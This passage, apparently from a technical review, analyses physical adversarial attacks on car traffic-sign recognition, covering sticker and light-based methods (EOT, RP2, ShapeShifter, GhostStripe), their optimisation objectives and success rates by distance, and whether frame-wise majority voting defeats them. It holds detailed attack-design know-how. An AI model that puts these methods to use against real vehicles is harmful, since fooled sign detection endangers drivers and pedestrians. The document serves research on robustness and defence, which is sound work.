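Here ρ is the correlation between any two readings, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always agree. With 25 readings and an assumed correlation of 0.2, the effective number of readings is 4.3. An attack that works in 40% of frames wins about 34% of votes, compared with 15% if the readings were independent, and one that works in 60% wins about 66% instead of 85%. Correlation therefore weakens both the protection voting gives against attacks that work in less than half of frames and the advantage it gives to those that work in more than half. Adding frames hardly changes this, because at a correlation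 of 0.2 the effective number cannot exceed five.

These figures are a rough guide. The formula assumes that every pair of readings is equally correlated, but neighbouring frames have much more in common than frames 50 metres apart. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) reviews research on the jury theorem and notes that a single number cannot capture the effect of correlation without further assumptions. Kaur and colleagues assume that frames are independent when they derive the minimum window length for their voting defence, VisionGuard*. Wang, Luo and colleagues do the same in part of their simulation, where they dropped detections at random within each distance band. This makes long gaps rarer than they would be on a road.

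When errors come in runs, their position can matter more than their number. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10 consecutive readings out of 25, and the other 15 are Stop. The car has to decide at reading 20, about 19 metres from the sign, by voting over the last nine readings (12 to 20).

| Readings in which the attack works | Distance from the sign | Wrong readings in the window | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
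| 1 to 10 | 76 to 49 m | 0 of 9 | Stop |
| 6 to 15 | 61 to 34 m | 4 of 9 | Stop |
| 7 to 16 | 58 to 31 m | 5 of 9 | Wrong label |
| 11 to 20 | 46 to 19 m | 9 of 9 | Wrong label |

The attack succeeds on 40% of frames in every row, which counts as weak under the binomial calculation. Moving the run by one reading (3 metres) changes the result.

A lock like the one Mishra and colleagues use would reverse the result in the first row if the system accepted such distant readings and their confidence was high enough. The system would lock the wrong label at the third reading, and later Stop readings would then have to beat that label's confidence by the set margin. How much early misreadings help an attack therefore depends on whether the system discards old readings or keeps its first decision.

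### A longer window delays the decision

A vote over all 25 readings would return Stop in every row of the table, by 15 votes to 10. But the last of those readings comes when the car is about 4 metres from the sign, too late to stop for it.

The car can decide before the window is full if enough readings agree. With a window of 25, a label needs 13 votes, and the thirteenth reading comes 4 seconds and about 36 metres after the first. With a window of five, the car can decide at the third reading, after 6 metres. Errors also take longer to correct with a long window. If the window holds 25 wrong labels when the attack stops working, the car needs 13 correct readings, or another 39 metres, before Stop has a majority.

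*Robust Computer-Vision based Construction Site Detection for Assistive-Technology Applications* (2025) reports the same trade-off for a vote over 50 frames. Longer windows gave steadier results but delayed the output, and going beyond 50 frames improved accuracy only marginally. At 30 frames a second, 50 frames take 1.7 seconds, during which a car at 60 mph travels 45 metres.

A faster car has less time to collect readings of each sign. At the top speed of Mishra and colleagues' road trial, 71 km/h, their system took about five readings a second, or one every 4 metres. That was enough to fill its five-label list for signs that stayed in view for two or three seconds. Some signs at junctions and motorway exits are visible for less time, and in a few cases the car passed a sign before the system had collected enough readings.

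Classifying more frames per second shortens the delay, but it takes more computing power and adds readings that are nearly copies of each other. When Mishra and colleagues classified every frame instead of every third, their system processed 13 frames a second instead of 32, and its F1 score, which combines missed signs and false reports, fell from 80.5 to 78.3. A short window avoids most of the delay but reduces the distance over which an attack has to work. With five readings 3 metres apart, three wrong ones in a row make a majority and cover only 6 metres of the approach.

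## How is one sticker made to work from many viewpoints?

An attacker can put only one pattern on a sign, but it has to produce the same wrong label in most of the images the car takes. The methods that Lu and colleagues tested optimise a perturbation for a single image, so the perturbation works from other positions only by luck. Expectation over transformation (EOT) and RP2 optimise one perturbation for its average effect over many views.

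### Expectation over transformation

In statistics, an expectation is an average over all possible outcomes. A transformation is any change to the picture between the attacker's design and the model's input, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. The attacker chooses a range of transformations, and a computer improves the design in small steps. At each step, it applies a few random transformations to the altered image and calculates how to change the design to make the target label more likely for each result. It averages these changes, adjusts the design slightly and repeats the process with new transformations. This requires white-box access because the calculation runs backwards through the model.

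In the 2018 version of the paper that Athalye and Sutskever first released in 2017, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues give the quantity that the computer maximises:

average over transformations t of [log P(target label | t(x′)) − λ × distance between t(x′) and t(x)]

x is the original image, x′ is the altered one, and P is the probability that the model gives the target label. The second term penalises visible changes, and λ sets the weight of that penalty.

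Because the score uses the logarithm of the target's probability, it rises most when the computer improves the sticker for views in which the attack fails completely. Raising the probability from 0.01 to 0.5 in one view adds 3.9 to the score, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 adds only 0.6. The attack doesn't have to work in every view to fool a majority vote, but a good average score can still hide a run of failures at one distance.

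In simulation, the team applied the method to 1,000 ordinary photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. When the altered photographs were randomly rotated, rescaled or otherwise distorted, the classifier gave the target label 96.4% of the time on average. The team also 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces and photographed each 100 times from many sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82 photographs and recognised it in two. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59 and recognised it in 10. A majority vote over either set would therefore have returned the attacker's label.

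These objects are better evidence about angle than about distance. The simulated views used to design them covered every rotation, but the greatest camera distance was only 1.2 times the smallest. In the example approach to a stop sign, the distance falls from 51 to 10 metres, a factor of five. The paper offers no guarantee outside the chosen range, and notes that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation.

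*DARTS* measured this trade-off on traffic signs. Its attack optimised each perturbation over simulated changes in perspective, brightness and image size. The table shows how often a classifier gave the target label to 440 altered signs, before and after random distortions of the same kinds.

| Simulated views used in the design | Success on the undistorted image | Success after random distortion | Average size of the perturbation |
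|---|---|---|---|
| No changes in perspective or brightness | 32% | 6% | 31.9 |
| Moderate changes | 54% | 37% | 37.7 |
| Stronger changes in perspective | 52% | 45% | 43.7 |

Larger perturbations also survive distortion better, so some of the improvement could come from size alone. In a separate comparison on GTSRB signs, with perturbations of nearly equal size, a standard single-image attack lost about half of its successes after distortion, while an attack designed using many views lost about 4%. Both comparisons gave the many-view attack an advantage, because they tested it on the same kinds of distortion used to design it.

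### The RP2 objective

RP2 applies the same idea to an existing road sign. Eykholt and colleagues look for the perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

λ × size of (M·δ) + NPS + average over images xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), target label)

**The size penalty**, λ × size of (M·δ), keeps the perturbation small. A higher λ makes the perturbation fainter but leaves less for the camera to pick up. The team raised λ for the right-turn sign, where it wanted a subtle perturbation confined to the arrow. When that attack succeeded, confidence in the target label was only 0.13 to 0.52, compared with 0.57 to 0.93 for a perturbed poster of a stop sign.

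**The mask**, M, is a grid of ones and zeros that allows changes in some parts of the image and blocks them elsewhere. It keeps the perturbation on the sign, since the attacker cannot control the background, and can shape it like graffiti. The team found that the mask's position affects how well the attack works. A preliminary run over the whole sign shows where the classifier is most sensitive, and the final mask allows changes in those areas.

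The non-printability score (NPS) penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. For each colour in the perturbation, it multiplies together the differences between that colour and every colour on a list of printable ones. If the colour is on the list, one difference is zero, so the product is zero and adds nothing to the score, whereas any other colour increases the score.

**The average loss** is the part that deals with viewpoint. J measures how far the classifier f's output is from the target label, and the sum averages J over many images of the sign. The function Tᵢ aligns the perturbation with each image, so if the sign is small and tilted in a photograph, the perturbation shrinks and tilts with it, as a real sticker would.

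In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes in three dimensions, placed a fixed patch in each and tested it from many camera positions. Optimising over views with realistic geometry widened the range of positions from which a patch worked, while the printability score and a smoothness penalty mainly changed how printable or smooth it was. Many patches that worked from their intended view still failed outside a narrow range, so using many views in the design does not ensure that a patch works from all of them.

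### Why RP2 uses real photographs

EOT simulates all of its views. Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulated transformations may miss some effects of complex physical conditions. They therefore photographed road signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added simulated crops, brightness changes and distortions to these images. Photographs capture camera blur, glare on the sign and the real background without anyone having to model them.

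Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues object that taking and preparing many photographs for each attack may be expensive or even infeasible. In *Rogue Signs*, the short version of *DARTS*, Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues (2018) also say their attack has an advantage over RP2 because it needs only one image.

Yuan and Zhang compared real photographs of patches in seven scenes with two kinds of simulation. Their three-dimensional reconstructions agreed with the photographs on the attack's success rate 99.3% of the time, against 93.5% for the usual method of distorting a flat patch and pasting it into an image. For close views from the side, the flat method could predict high success when the real patch almost never worked. The study tested ways to evaluate attacks rather than design them, but an attacker who relies on the flat method could make the same mistake.

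Neither RP2 nor *DARTS* shows whether the photographs are necessary. Eykholt and colleagues did not report a version of RP2 without them, and *DARTS* used different signs, classifiers and measures of success. A later benchmark, *REAP* (2022), combines the two approaches. For each of 14,651 signs in real road images, it supplies a transformation that fits a digital patch to that sign's size, orientation and lighting. Researchers can then optimise or test a patch on thousands of real views without having to photograph it in each one.

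### Tests in the laboratory and from a car

For the laboratory tests, Eykholt and colleagues photographed each attacked sign from 15 positions, five at 5 feet (1.5 metres) away and ten between 10 and 40 feet away. The drive-by rates are shares of the sampled video frames. All the attacks in the table were on stop signs.

| Perturbation | Classifier | Target label | Success in the laboratory | Success in the drive-by test |
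|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a whole sign, subtly altered | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers shaped like graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white art stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

In the drive-by baseline, LISA-CNN read the clean stop sign correctly in every sampled frame, so its ordinary errors do not explain the results. All three drive-by attack rates are well above one half, so each attack would win a majority vote over all the sampled frames. An attack that succeeds in 84.8% of frames would also win about 97% of five-frame votes if the frames were independent.

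However, they are not independent, and the paper does not say where in the approach the failures occurred or how many frames there were. The two lower rates would fit 28 successes in 33 frames and 28 in 32, for example. If those were the counts, four or five failures in a row could have lost the attacker a vote over five readings.

In the laboratory tests on GTSRB-CNN, the average success rate hides a cluster of failures at one angle. The attack succeeded in 12 of 15 positions (80%), but two of its three failures were at 15°, from 10 and 15 feet. The four readings at that angle, from 20 feet to 5 feet, were Speed Limit 80, Stop, Stop and Speed Limit 80, so a vote over them would be tied.

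### A vote over the graffiti readings

Eykholt and colleagues did not report a majority vote, but their published readings are enough to compute one. The graffiti stickers are the most informative case because they had the lowest success rate of the attacks on stop signs.

| Distance | Positions | Speed Limit 45 | Stop | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 feet (1.5 m) | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 feet (3.0 m) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
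| 15 feet (4.6 m) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 feet (6.1 m) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 25, 30 and 40 feet (7.6, 9.1 and 12.2 m) | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| All distances | 15 | 10 | 4 | 1 |

Speed Limit 45 wins a majority of all 15 readings, with 10 votes. It gets nine of the ten votes at 10 feet and beyond, but at 5 feet Stop wins with three of the five. Whether the stickers defeat majority voting therefore depends on which readings are in the voting window.

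Weighting each vote by its confidence would help the attacker, because it raises the share for the target label, Speed Limit 45, from 67% to 76%. The ten readings for that label have a total confidence of 5.56, compared with 1.53 for Stop and 0.21 for Yield. The classifier's confidence in the wrong label was highest at 15 and 20 feet, and its confidence in any label was much lower at 5 feet.

The readings taken straight in front of the sign are the closest in this grid to what a car would record as it approached. The six readings from 40 feet to 10 feet are all Speed Limit 45, and the seventh, at 5 feet, is Stop. A rolling vote over the last three readings would return Speed Limit 45 every time, because the only correct reading comes last, when the other two in the vote are wrong.

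The grid has one photograph per position rather than continuous video, and a third of the photographs are from 5 feet, a distance a passing car may never reach. In the example approach, the camera passes 3 metres (about 10 feet) to the side of the sign, so none of the 5-foot readings would occur. The grid extends only to 40 feet, which covers about the last three of the car's 25 readings. On that path, the car would see the sign from 40 feet at an angle of about 14°, but the team photographed it straight on from that distance. The missing views could favour either the attacker or the defence, so drive-by tests are better evidence, but there is no drive-by result for the graffiti stickers.

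In the team's test on a coffee mug, failures also occurred at the far end of the range. A sticker made the standard image classifier Inception-v3 label the mug a cash machine in nine of the ten photographs taken from 8 to 24 inches. From 28 and 32 inches, it labelled the mug a "pitcher" in three of four photographs. A majority vote at close range would therefore return the attacker's label, while a vote over the farthest photographs would return "pitcher", which is also wrong.

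### What the RP2 tests leave out

The most important simplification is that a person cropped every image to the sign before classification, so the sign filled the image as it did in the photographs used to design the perturbation. Eykholt and colleagues later retested the art stickers with random crops that kept most or all of the sign in view. Targeted success fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. At those rates, the attack would still usually win a majority vote, but by a much smaller margin.

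The untargeted rates in that retest were 90% and 100%. GTSRB-CNN therefore never returned Stop, so no way of counting its votes could have produced the correct label. A strict majority vote might have returned no label if the wrong readings were split among enough different labels.

The drive-by tests took place on a straight track at 0 to 20 mph. The published rates are shares of frames, so they give more weight to the parts of the drive where the car moved more slowly. Motion blur increases at higher speeds, but the tests do not show whether blur would weaken the perturbation or the classifier's recognition of the real sign more.

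The choice of classifier also has a large effect. Pavlitska, Müller and Zöllner (2024), in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Classifiers beyond Standard Baselines*, trained the two RP2 networks and a third, CNN-STN, on both LISA and GTSRB. CNN-STN has a component that learns to straighten and centre the sign. They designed stop-sign perturbations over simulated views, without RP2's photographs, then pinned printed copies to a wall and moved a camera towards them. The table gives the share of readings with the target label.

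| Network | Trained on LISA: inconspicuous attack | Trained on LISA: visible attack | Trained on GTSRB: inconspicuous attack | Trained on GTSRB: visible attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LISA-CNN | 100% | 100% | 1.7% | 39% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 52% | 61% | 2.7% | 4.6% |
| CNN-STN | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Only five of the 12 combinations exceed 50%, the level needed to win a vote over the whole recording. LISA-CNN trained on LISA, the combination behind RP2's best results, is the easiest to attack. When the researchers trained the same network on German signs, the inconspicuous attack almost stopped working. They suggest that LISA's smaller size makes models trained on it more vulnerable. In digital tests, five general-purpose image networks were also harder to fool than the traditional sign classifiers.

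With one print for each combination, there are too few results to rank the networks reliably. They do show that RP2's success rates cannot be assumed to hold for other classifiers. Even so, *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests its attack only on LISA-CNN, which it describes as the most common model for traffic sign recognition.

### DARTS and frames without a detection

*DARTS* replaced the hand cropping with its circle detector, which searched every fifth frame. The researchers printed posters 30 inches (76 cm) across and drove towards them at about 16 km/h from about 25 metres away. They tested two examples of each of three kinds of sign, with three runs for each result:

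- Real traffic signs with a perturbation produced the target label in 92.8% of frames with a detection.
- Blank circular signs with coloured shapes or words produced it in 96.5%.
- Company logos with a perturbation produced it in 52.5%.

The blank signs and logos are appearing attacks.

The percentages count only frames in which the system detected a sign:

drive-by success = frames in which the system gives the target label ÷ frames in which it detects a sign

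The published success rate leaves out frames in which the detector found no circle, and probably also low-confidence readings, which the system discards as false detections. At 16 km/h, a 25-metre approach gives about 34 readings. If the system detected a sign in only ten of them and gave the target label in nine, the published rate would be 90%, but the target would have appeared in only 26% of the readings. *DARTS* does not report how many frames had no detection, so its results could describe either a stable false reading or an intermittent one.

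The difference matters most for appearing attacks. A system that votes only over detections would accept the false sign by nine votes to one, while a system that requires a detection in at least half of all frames would reject it. Eykholt and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by comparing each attacked view with a clean one. A blank sign or a logo has no correct traffic-sign label to compare with, so the total number of frames would be the natural denominator. *Rogue Signs* defines success as a share of all frames in its introduction, but reports it as a share of "detected frames" in its results section.

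For the road tests, the researchers also chose the signs that had done best in simulation. The simulated success rate across all 440 altered traffic signs was only 37%, so the 92.8% describes an attacker's best designs. A real attacker could make the same selection. For both real traffic signs, the original and target labels were speed limits, and *DARTS* acknowledges that this similarity may have helped. The logo result averages two signs, so it doesn't show whether both came close to a majority or one succeeded while the other failed.

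*DARTS* also proposes an attack that depends on the viewing angle. Lenticular printing places small lenses over two interleaved pictures so that a person sees one and a camera at a different height records the other. The classifier classified three such signs as intended in photographs taken indoors from 1.9 metres away. But the lenses require the two lines of sight to differ by at least 12.5°. At 10 metres, the driver's eyes and the camera would have to be about 2.2 metres apart, far more than in an ordinary car, so the driver would see the same false sign the camera records for most of the approach.

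## Do such attacks survive when the system must find the sign itself?

The RP2 tests used hand-cropped images, so they left out the detector that a car needs to find the sign. Lu, Sibai and colleagues, who had given the original reassurance, tested whether RP2's signs could fool a detector in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). They ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the RP2 team's photographs and drive-by videos. Both detectors found the stop sign in every photograph of an attacked sign. In the videos, they detected the attacked signs about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers gave no frame counts because they thought the effect was too strong to need statistics.

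### Why a detector is harder to fool

Lu and colleagues attribute the result mainly to how detectors choose their boxes. Faster R-CNN proposes regions that may contain an object and then labels each one, while YOLO divides the image into a grid and predicts boxes and labels for every cell. Neither places its boxes exactly. Tests usually accept a box if its overlap with the correct box is at least half the area the two cover together. A box of the right size would pass even if shifted sideways by a third of its width. The sign's position in the box therefore varies, and a perturbation has to work in all of these positions.

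Careful cropping hides this problem and removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so it may partly explain RP2's success at many distances. The researchers add that RP2's classifiers received only 32×32 pixels, whereas each YOLO prediction uses at least 64×64, including some of the sign's surroundings.

*Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019) describes a widespread belief that detectors are much harder to fool than classifiers, partly because they evaluate thousands of candidate boxes. An attack that hides a sign has to suppress every box that covers it, since one confident box is enough for a detection.

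However, we cannot tell from the October test how much the boxes mattered, because it was also a transfer attack. The RP2 team had designed its signs against two small classifiers, and the networks in this test were very different. The YOLO model's 80 labels included only one road sign, the stop sign, so it could not have returned Speed Limit 45. Eykholt and colleagues' retest with random crops suggests that shifting boxes weaken an attack without defeating it. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical object that fooled a detector, not that detectors were immune.

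### Designing a pattern against the detector

Lu and colleagues produced such an object two months later, for *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They filmed 22 approaches to stop signs and took five frames from each. They used 12 of the videos to design a pattern that lowered the highest "stop sign" score Faster R-CNN gave any box, averaged over the frames. Because the detector generated its own boxes, the design had to allow for their inaccuracy.

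All three of their patterns worked when the team inserted them digitally into videos. The two milder ones made little difference when printed and attached to a real stop sign. Faster R-CNN detected the signs carrying them in 65% and 43% of frames, compared with 58% and 48% for clean signs nearby. Only the third pattern, which changed the sign drastically, had a clear effect. The table combines its results for a dark and a bright print, each filmed against trees and against the sky.

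| Distance | Faster R-CNN detects the attacked sign | Faster R-CNN detects the clean sign | YOLO detects the attacked sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far | 14 of 89 frames (16%) | 48 of 85 (56%) | 27 of 89 (30%) |
| Medium | 8 of 51 (16%) | 40 of 51 (78%) | 34 of 51 (67%) |
| Near | 56 of 69 (81%) | 63 of 69 (91%) | 44 of 69 (64%) |

Against Faster R-CNN, the pattern would defeat a majority vote at far and medium range, but not at near range. A car with this detector would find the sign late. Whether it could still stop depends on where "near" begins, which the paper does not give in metres. Against YOLO, which the pattern was not optimised to fool, it would defeat the vote only at far range.

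The results at far distances probably overstate how well the attack works. The clean sign was 20 inches wide and the attacked one 30, so the clean sign was harder to see from a distance. In one set of recordings against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed the clean sign in all 24 far frames, so there were no detections for the attack to prevent.

The pattern is coarse, which is consistent with its strength at long range. When the team halved the resolution of the images and enlarged them again, Faster R-CNN detected the attacked sign in 72 of 209 frames, down from 78. Patterns restricted to a small part of the sign, as a sticker would be, worked only occasionally, and only on distant signs.

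### RP2 against detectors

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) adapts RP2 to YOLO v2, which predicts five boxes for each cell of a 19×19 grid, or 1,805 boxes per image. The optimisation reduces the highest stop-sign probability among these boxes. Early perturbations failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, so the team simulated random positions and rotations. The team also replaced RP2's size penalty with one that favours smooth patterns, because pixelated ones lost their effect with distance.

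The team filmed each attacked sign starting from 30 feet (9 metres) away, until the sign left the camera's view. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector found no stop sign. The team had not optimised the perturbations for Faster R-CNN, so the results for that detector measure how well the attack transfers.

| Perturbation | YOLO v2, indoors | YOLO v2, outdoors | Faster R-CNN, indoors | Faster R-CNN, outdoors |
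|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | 85.6% | 72.5% | 85.9% | 40.2% |
| Two stickers | 85.0% | 63.5% | 58.9% | 18.9% |

Eykholt and colleagues note that a real system would generally act on a majority of predictions, and that their attack hides the sign in most frames. The attack does so against YOLO v2, but outdoors neither perturbation hid the sign from Faster R-CNN often enough to defeat a majority vote. Those transfer rates may still be too high, because this version of Faster R-CNN reported a sign only at a confidence of 80% or more, which makes the sign easier to hide. The published rates also aren't compared with results for a clean sign, so they include any frames in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign.

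The distance is the larger problem. In the example approach at 20 mph, the car covers the last 9 metres in one second and takes three of its 25 readings there. A car that had recognised the sign before then would already be braking.

### ShapeShifter's drive-by test

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018) applied EOT to Faster R-CNN in *ShapeShifter*. They averaged the attack's score over all the regions the detector proposed, and over random sizes, rotations and backgrounds. They changed only the red part of a printed stop sign and left the lettering white so people could still read it.

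For the drive-by test, they set up each printed sign beside a real one in a parking lot. They drove towards the pair from about 200 feet (61 metres) away at 5 to 15 mph. Faster R-CNN found the real sign in every frame, so its ordinary errors cannot account for these results:

- The sign designed to look like a person to the detector produced "person" in 190 of 405 frames (47%), "stop sign" in one, and no detection in the other 214.
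- The sign designed to produce "sports ball" did so in 36% of 445 frames and never produced "stop sign".
- The untargeted sign produced no detection in 361 of 367 frames and "bird" in the other six.

All three attacks would hide the sign even from a system that needs only three detections in the whole approach. The "person" sign would also succeed as a targeted attack if the system voted over detections, winning by 190 to one, but it would narrowly fail if it needed a majority of all frames.

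This is the best early evidence that an attack on a detector can keep working throughout a car's approach to a sign, though each pattern was tested in only one slow drive and the attacker had white-box access. Chen and colleagues also tested seven other detectors on their 15 indoor photographs of each sign. The "person" pattern hid the stop sign from three of these detectors in most photographs, and the "sports ball" pattern did so for one. The untargeted pattern did so for none, although it had hidden the sign from Faster R-CNN in almost every frame of the drive.

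### Why near and far views conflict

The indoor photographs of the "sports ball" sign show one way a targeted attack can fail as the camera gets closer. From 20 to 40 feet, the detector labelled the sign a sports ball in all five photographs. At 10 and 15 feet, it labelled it a cake in all five. At 5 feet, it returned "cake" three times, "sports ball" once and "stop sign" once. A vote over all 15 positions would return "cake", which was not the attack's target.

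It is difficult for one pattern to work both close up and far away. Fine patterns blur with distance, while coarse ones can be too large close up. Many detectors also use separate grids for large and small objects, so different parts of the network detect the sign as the car approaches. A change that helps the attack against one part may have no effect on another.

In *Seeing isn't Believing*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2018) handle changes in distance by placing a small pattern designed for short range inside a larger one designed for long range. From far away, the small pattern shrinks to a few pixels, so the larger one presumably determines the result. Up close, the small pattern covers enough pixels to produce the label by itself.

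They used nested patterns only for appearing attacks. For hiding attacks, they disrupted the detector's internal features as well as its final output, and they credit this with a 7% gain in distance and angle. They also trained the hiding attacks on simulated backgrounds in which the sign would normally appear.

Zhao and colleagues tested their attacks at distances of 1 to 25 metres and angles of up to 60° on either side. They chose a longer range than earlier studies partly because a car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to brake on a dry road. Their best success rate was 92.4%. In different outdoor settings, the rates were above 60% for YOLO v3 and above 78% for Faster R-CNN. Either rate is enough to win a majority vote over all the frames, but an attack that succeeds in 60% of frames could easily lose a vote over a short window if its failures cluster in one distance band.

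### Results by distance, angle and light

The most detailed measurements come from Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They trained YOLO v5 on Chinese road signs and attacked a 40 km/h speed-limit sign. Their simulated views added camera blur and low resolution to the usual changes in angle and brightness. They filmed the printed signs in five distance bands from 0 to 30 metres and at angles of up to 60°, on a sunny day, a cloudy day and at night. Each combination has more than 200 frames, and the night tests stop at 25 metres.

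They tested four attacks: one to hide the sign, one to make a meaningless pattern appear as a 5 km/h limit, an untargeted one, and a targeted one that turned 40 into 60. The last column of the table gives each attack's success rate, measured from a car driving towards the sign at 20 to 30 km/h on a sunny day.

| Attack | Strongest results | Weakest results | From a moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | Sunny day | 50% on a cloudy day at 25–30 m, within 30° of straight on | 96% |
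| Appearing | Night, 10–20 m | Almost none beyond 25 m by day, very low within 10 m at night | 60% |
| Untargeted | Daylight, shorter distances | Below 20% on a cloudy day at 25–30 m, from 30° to 45° | 90% |
| Targeted | 10–20 m, within 45° | Steep fall beyond 20 m by day, almost none within 10 m at night | 93% |

All four attacks average above 50% from the moving car, but success varies widely with distance. On a sunny day, the targeted attack worked in 54% of frames at 20–25 metres and 3% at 25–30 metres. If the car had spent equal time on every metre, even a perfect rate within 20 metres would have given an average of 76%, not the reported 93%. One likely reason for the gap is that the formula for this attack leaves out frames in which the detector misreads the clean sign, and those frames are most common far away.

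The sign's height also affects the attack's success at each distance. When Jia and colleagues raised the sign from 1.5 to 5.5 metres above the ground, the targeted attack's success at 25–30 metres rose from 3% to 57%, while its success within 10 metres fell by 45 percentage points. They attribute several of the failures at night to light reflecting off the sign and covering the perturbation.

A car has to recognise a stop sign early enough to brake, but a speed limit applies only from the sign onwards, so the car can still correct a mistake using its last readings. At night, a short voting window over the final 10 metres would probably defeat the targeted attack.

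The attacks also differ in how well they transfer to detectors trained on the same signs:

| Attack | Faster R-CNN | SSD | RetinaNet | CenterNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding | 95% | 95% | 71% | 98% |
| Appearing | 55% | 28% | 12% | 20% |
| Untargeted | 100% | 100% | 52% | 48% |
| Targeted | 59% | 46% | 2% | 0% |

Jia and colleagues explain that hiding and untargeted attacks only have to remove the real sign's features, whereas the other two attacks also have to imitate the features of a different sign. An attacker without access to the model could therefore expect to defeat majority voting by hiding the sign, but usually not by making the car read a sign of the attacker's choice. In a test on a 2021 production car, the hiding and untargeted attacks also stopped the car from displaying the correct speed limit.

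### A recent attack along the sign's edge

Newer work often aims to make the perturbation less noticeable, which leaves less for a distant camera to capture. *The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) restricts the perturbation to a thin ring around the edge of the sign and matches its colour and texture to the surroundings.

They printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and from 15° to either side. The attack succeeded in 78.3% of the photographs against GTSRB-CNN, the model they designed it for, and in 43% to 52% against three other classifiers. Success was similar at all three angles but fell with distance. All four classifiers read the clean prints correctly from every position.

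Ji and colleagues suggest that the small prints lost image quality at longer range, but this may not fully explain the fall. With a typical phone lens, a print as wide as the page would still be about 300 pixels wide at 1.5 metres, and the classifiers use only 128.

Like the A4 prints of Lu and colleagues in July 2017, these represent only the last few metres before a full-size sign. The team also cropped the photographs before classifying them. The results therefore do not show whether the edge pattern would fool a detector, or work at all from the distances at which a car has to decide.

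### How much of the approach the tests cover

A high success rate in a test shows that an attack would win a vote across the whole approach only if the test covers enough of the approach. The table compares the tests with the example approach, in which a majority requires 13 of 25 readings.

| Test | Longest distance | Readings covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues, edge pattern | About 5 m (full-size equivalent) | 1 or 2 |
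| Eykholt and colleagues, RP2 for detectors | 9 m | 3 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 25 m | 8 |
| Jia and colleagues | 30 m | 10 |
| Chen and colleagues, ShapeShifter | 61 m | 20 |

Only ShapeShifter's test covers a majority of the readings. Its signs would defeat majority voting if the aim were to hide the sign from the detector they were designed for. The other attacks could defeat a vote over a short window, but their success at greater distances is unknown.

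Whether the attacks by Jia and colleagues would beat majority voting depends on how far away the car can read signs. With their cameras, YOLO v5 read even clean signs much less reliably beyond 25 metres, so most of the useful readings fall within the tested range, and both the hiding and the targeted attack would probably succeed by day. If the car can read signs from 51 metres, it gets 17 readings, and a majority is nine. The hiding attack could just reach nine with the ten readings from the last 30 metres. The targeted attack would get only about eight of those ten, so it would also have to work farther away, where its success rate had already fallen almost to zero.

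## How do attacks with light keep the reading stable?

A sticker's pattern stays the same as the car approaches, so consecutive images of it are nearly identical. Flickering light can put a different pattern on the sign in every image, even if the car has barely moved. If these patterns cause different wrong labels, the wrong votes are split and the correct label may still win. An attacker who uses flickering light therefore has to control its timing as well as how the pattern looks from different distances.

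Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) built GhostStripe and tested it with and without this timing, and their paper, *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, shows how much the timing matters. A lamp near the sign flickers too fast for people to notice, but the car's camera records coloured stripes across the sign.

### How flickering light becomes stripes

The stripes come from the rolling shutter, which most consumer cameras and many car cameras use. As Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Perturbations*, explain, a global shutter exposes every pixel at the same time, whereas a rolling shutter exposes the image row by row, each row slightly later than the one above. If the light changes colour in the meantime, different rows record different colours. For each pixel, the result is:

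recorded value = value under ambient light + value under the lamp at full power × average lamp intensity while that row was exposed

The formula also shows two limits of the attack. Strong daylight increases the first term, so the stripes become faint. A long exposure makes neighbouring rows collect nearly the same light, so the stripes blur into each other.

### Why the stripes drift

The lamp repeats one sequence of colours. If each repeat lasts exactly as long as the interval between frames, the stripes fall on the same rows in every frame. If the two differ by a tenth of that interval, the stripes shift by a tenth of the image's height with each frame and return to their starting rows after ten frames. At 30 frames a second, they would roll through the image three times a second, and the label could change with each shift.

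Sayles and colleagues designed a light sequence to work on average across all the points at which a camera frame could start, much as EOT averages over viewpoints. They did not synchronise the lamp with the camera. In their tests on everyday objects, the classifier gave the target label to up to 84% of images.

The car's movement is also a problem, because the sign moves through the image and grows even if the stripes stay on the same rows. As the car in the example approaches from 30 to 10 metres, the sign becomes three times as tall in the image, so three times as many stripes would cross it.

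GhostStripe1, the simpler of the two versions, repeats the sequence at the camera's frame rate, which stops the stripes from rolling. The system also tracks the car with a roadside sensor, calculates where the sign will appear in the image and how large it will be, and adjusts the light so that the pattern grows with the sign. The stripes keep roughly the same position on the sign, but the attacker cannot choose that position or the resulting wrong label, because the system does not detect when each frame begins.

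GhostStripe2 adds a sensor to the victim's car that detects the start of each frame. This lets the attacker place the stripes as designed and aim for a chosen label, but someone must first get physical access to the car.

### What stabilisation adds

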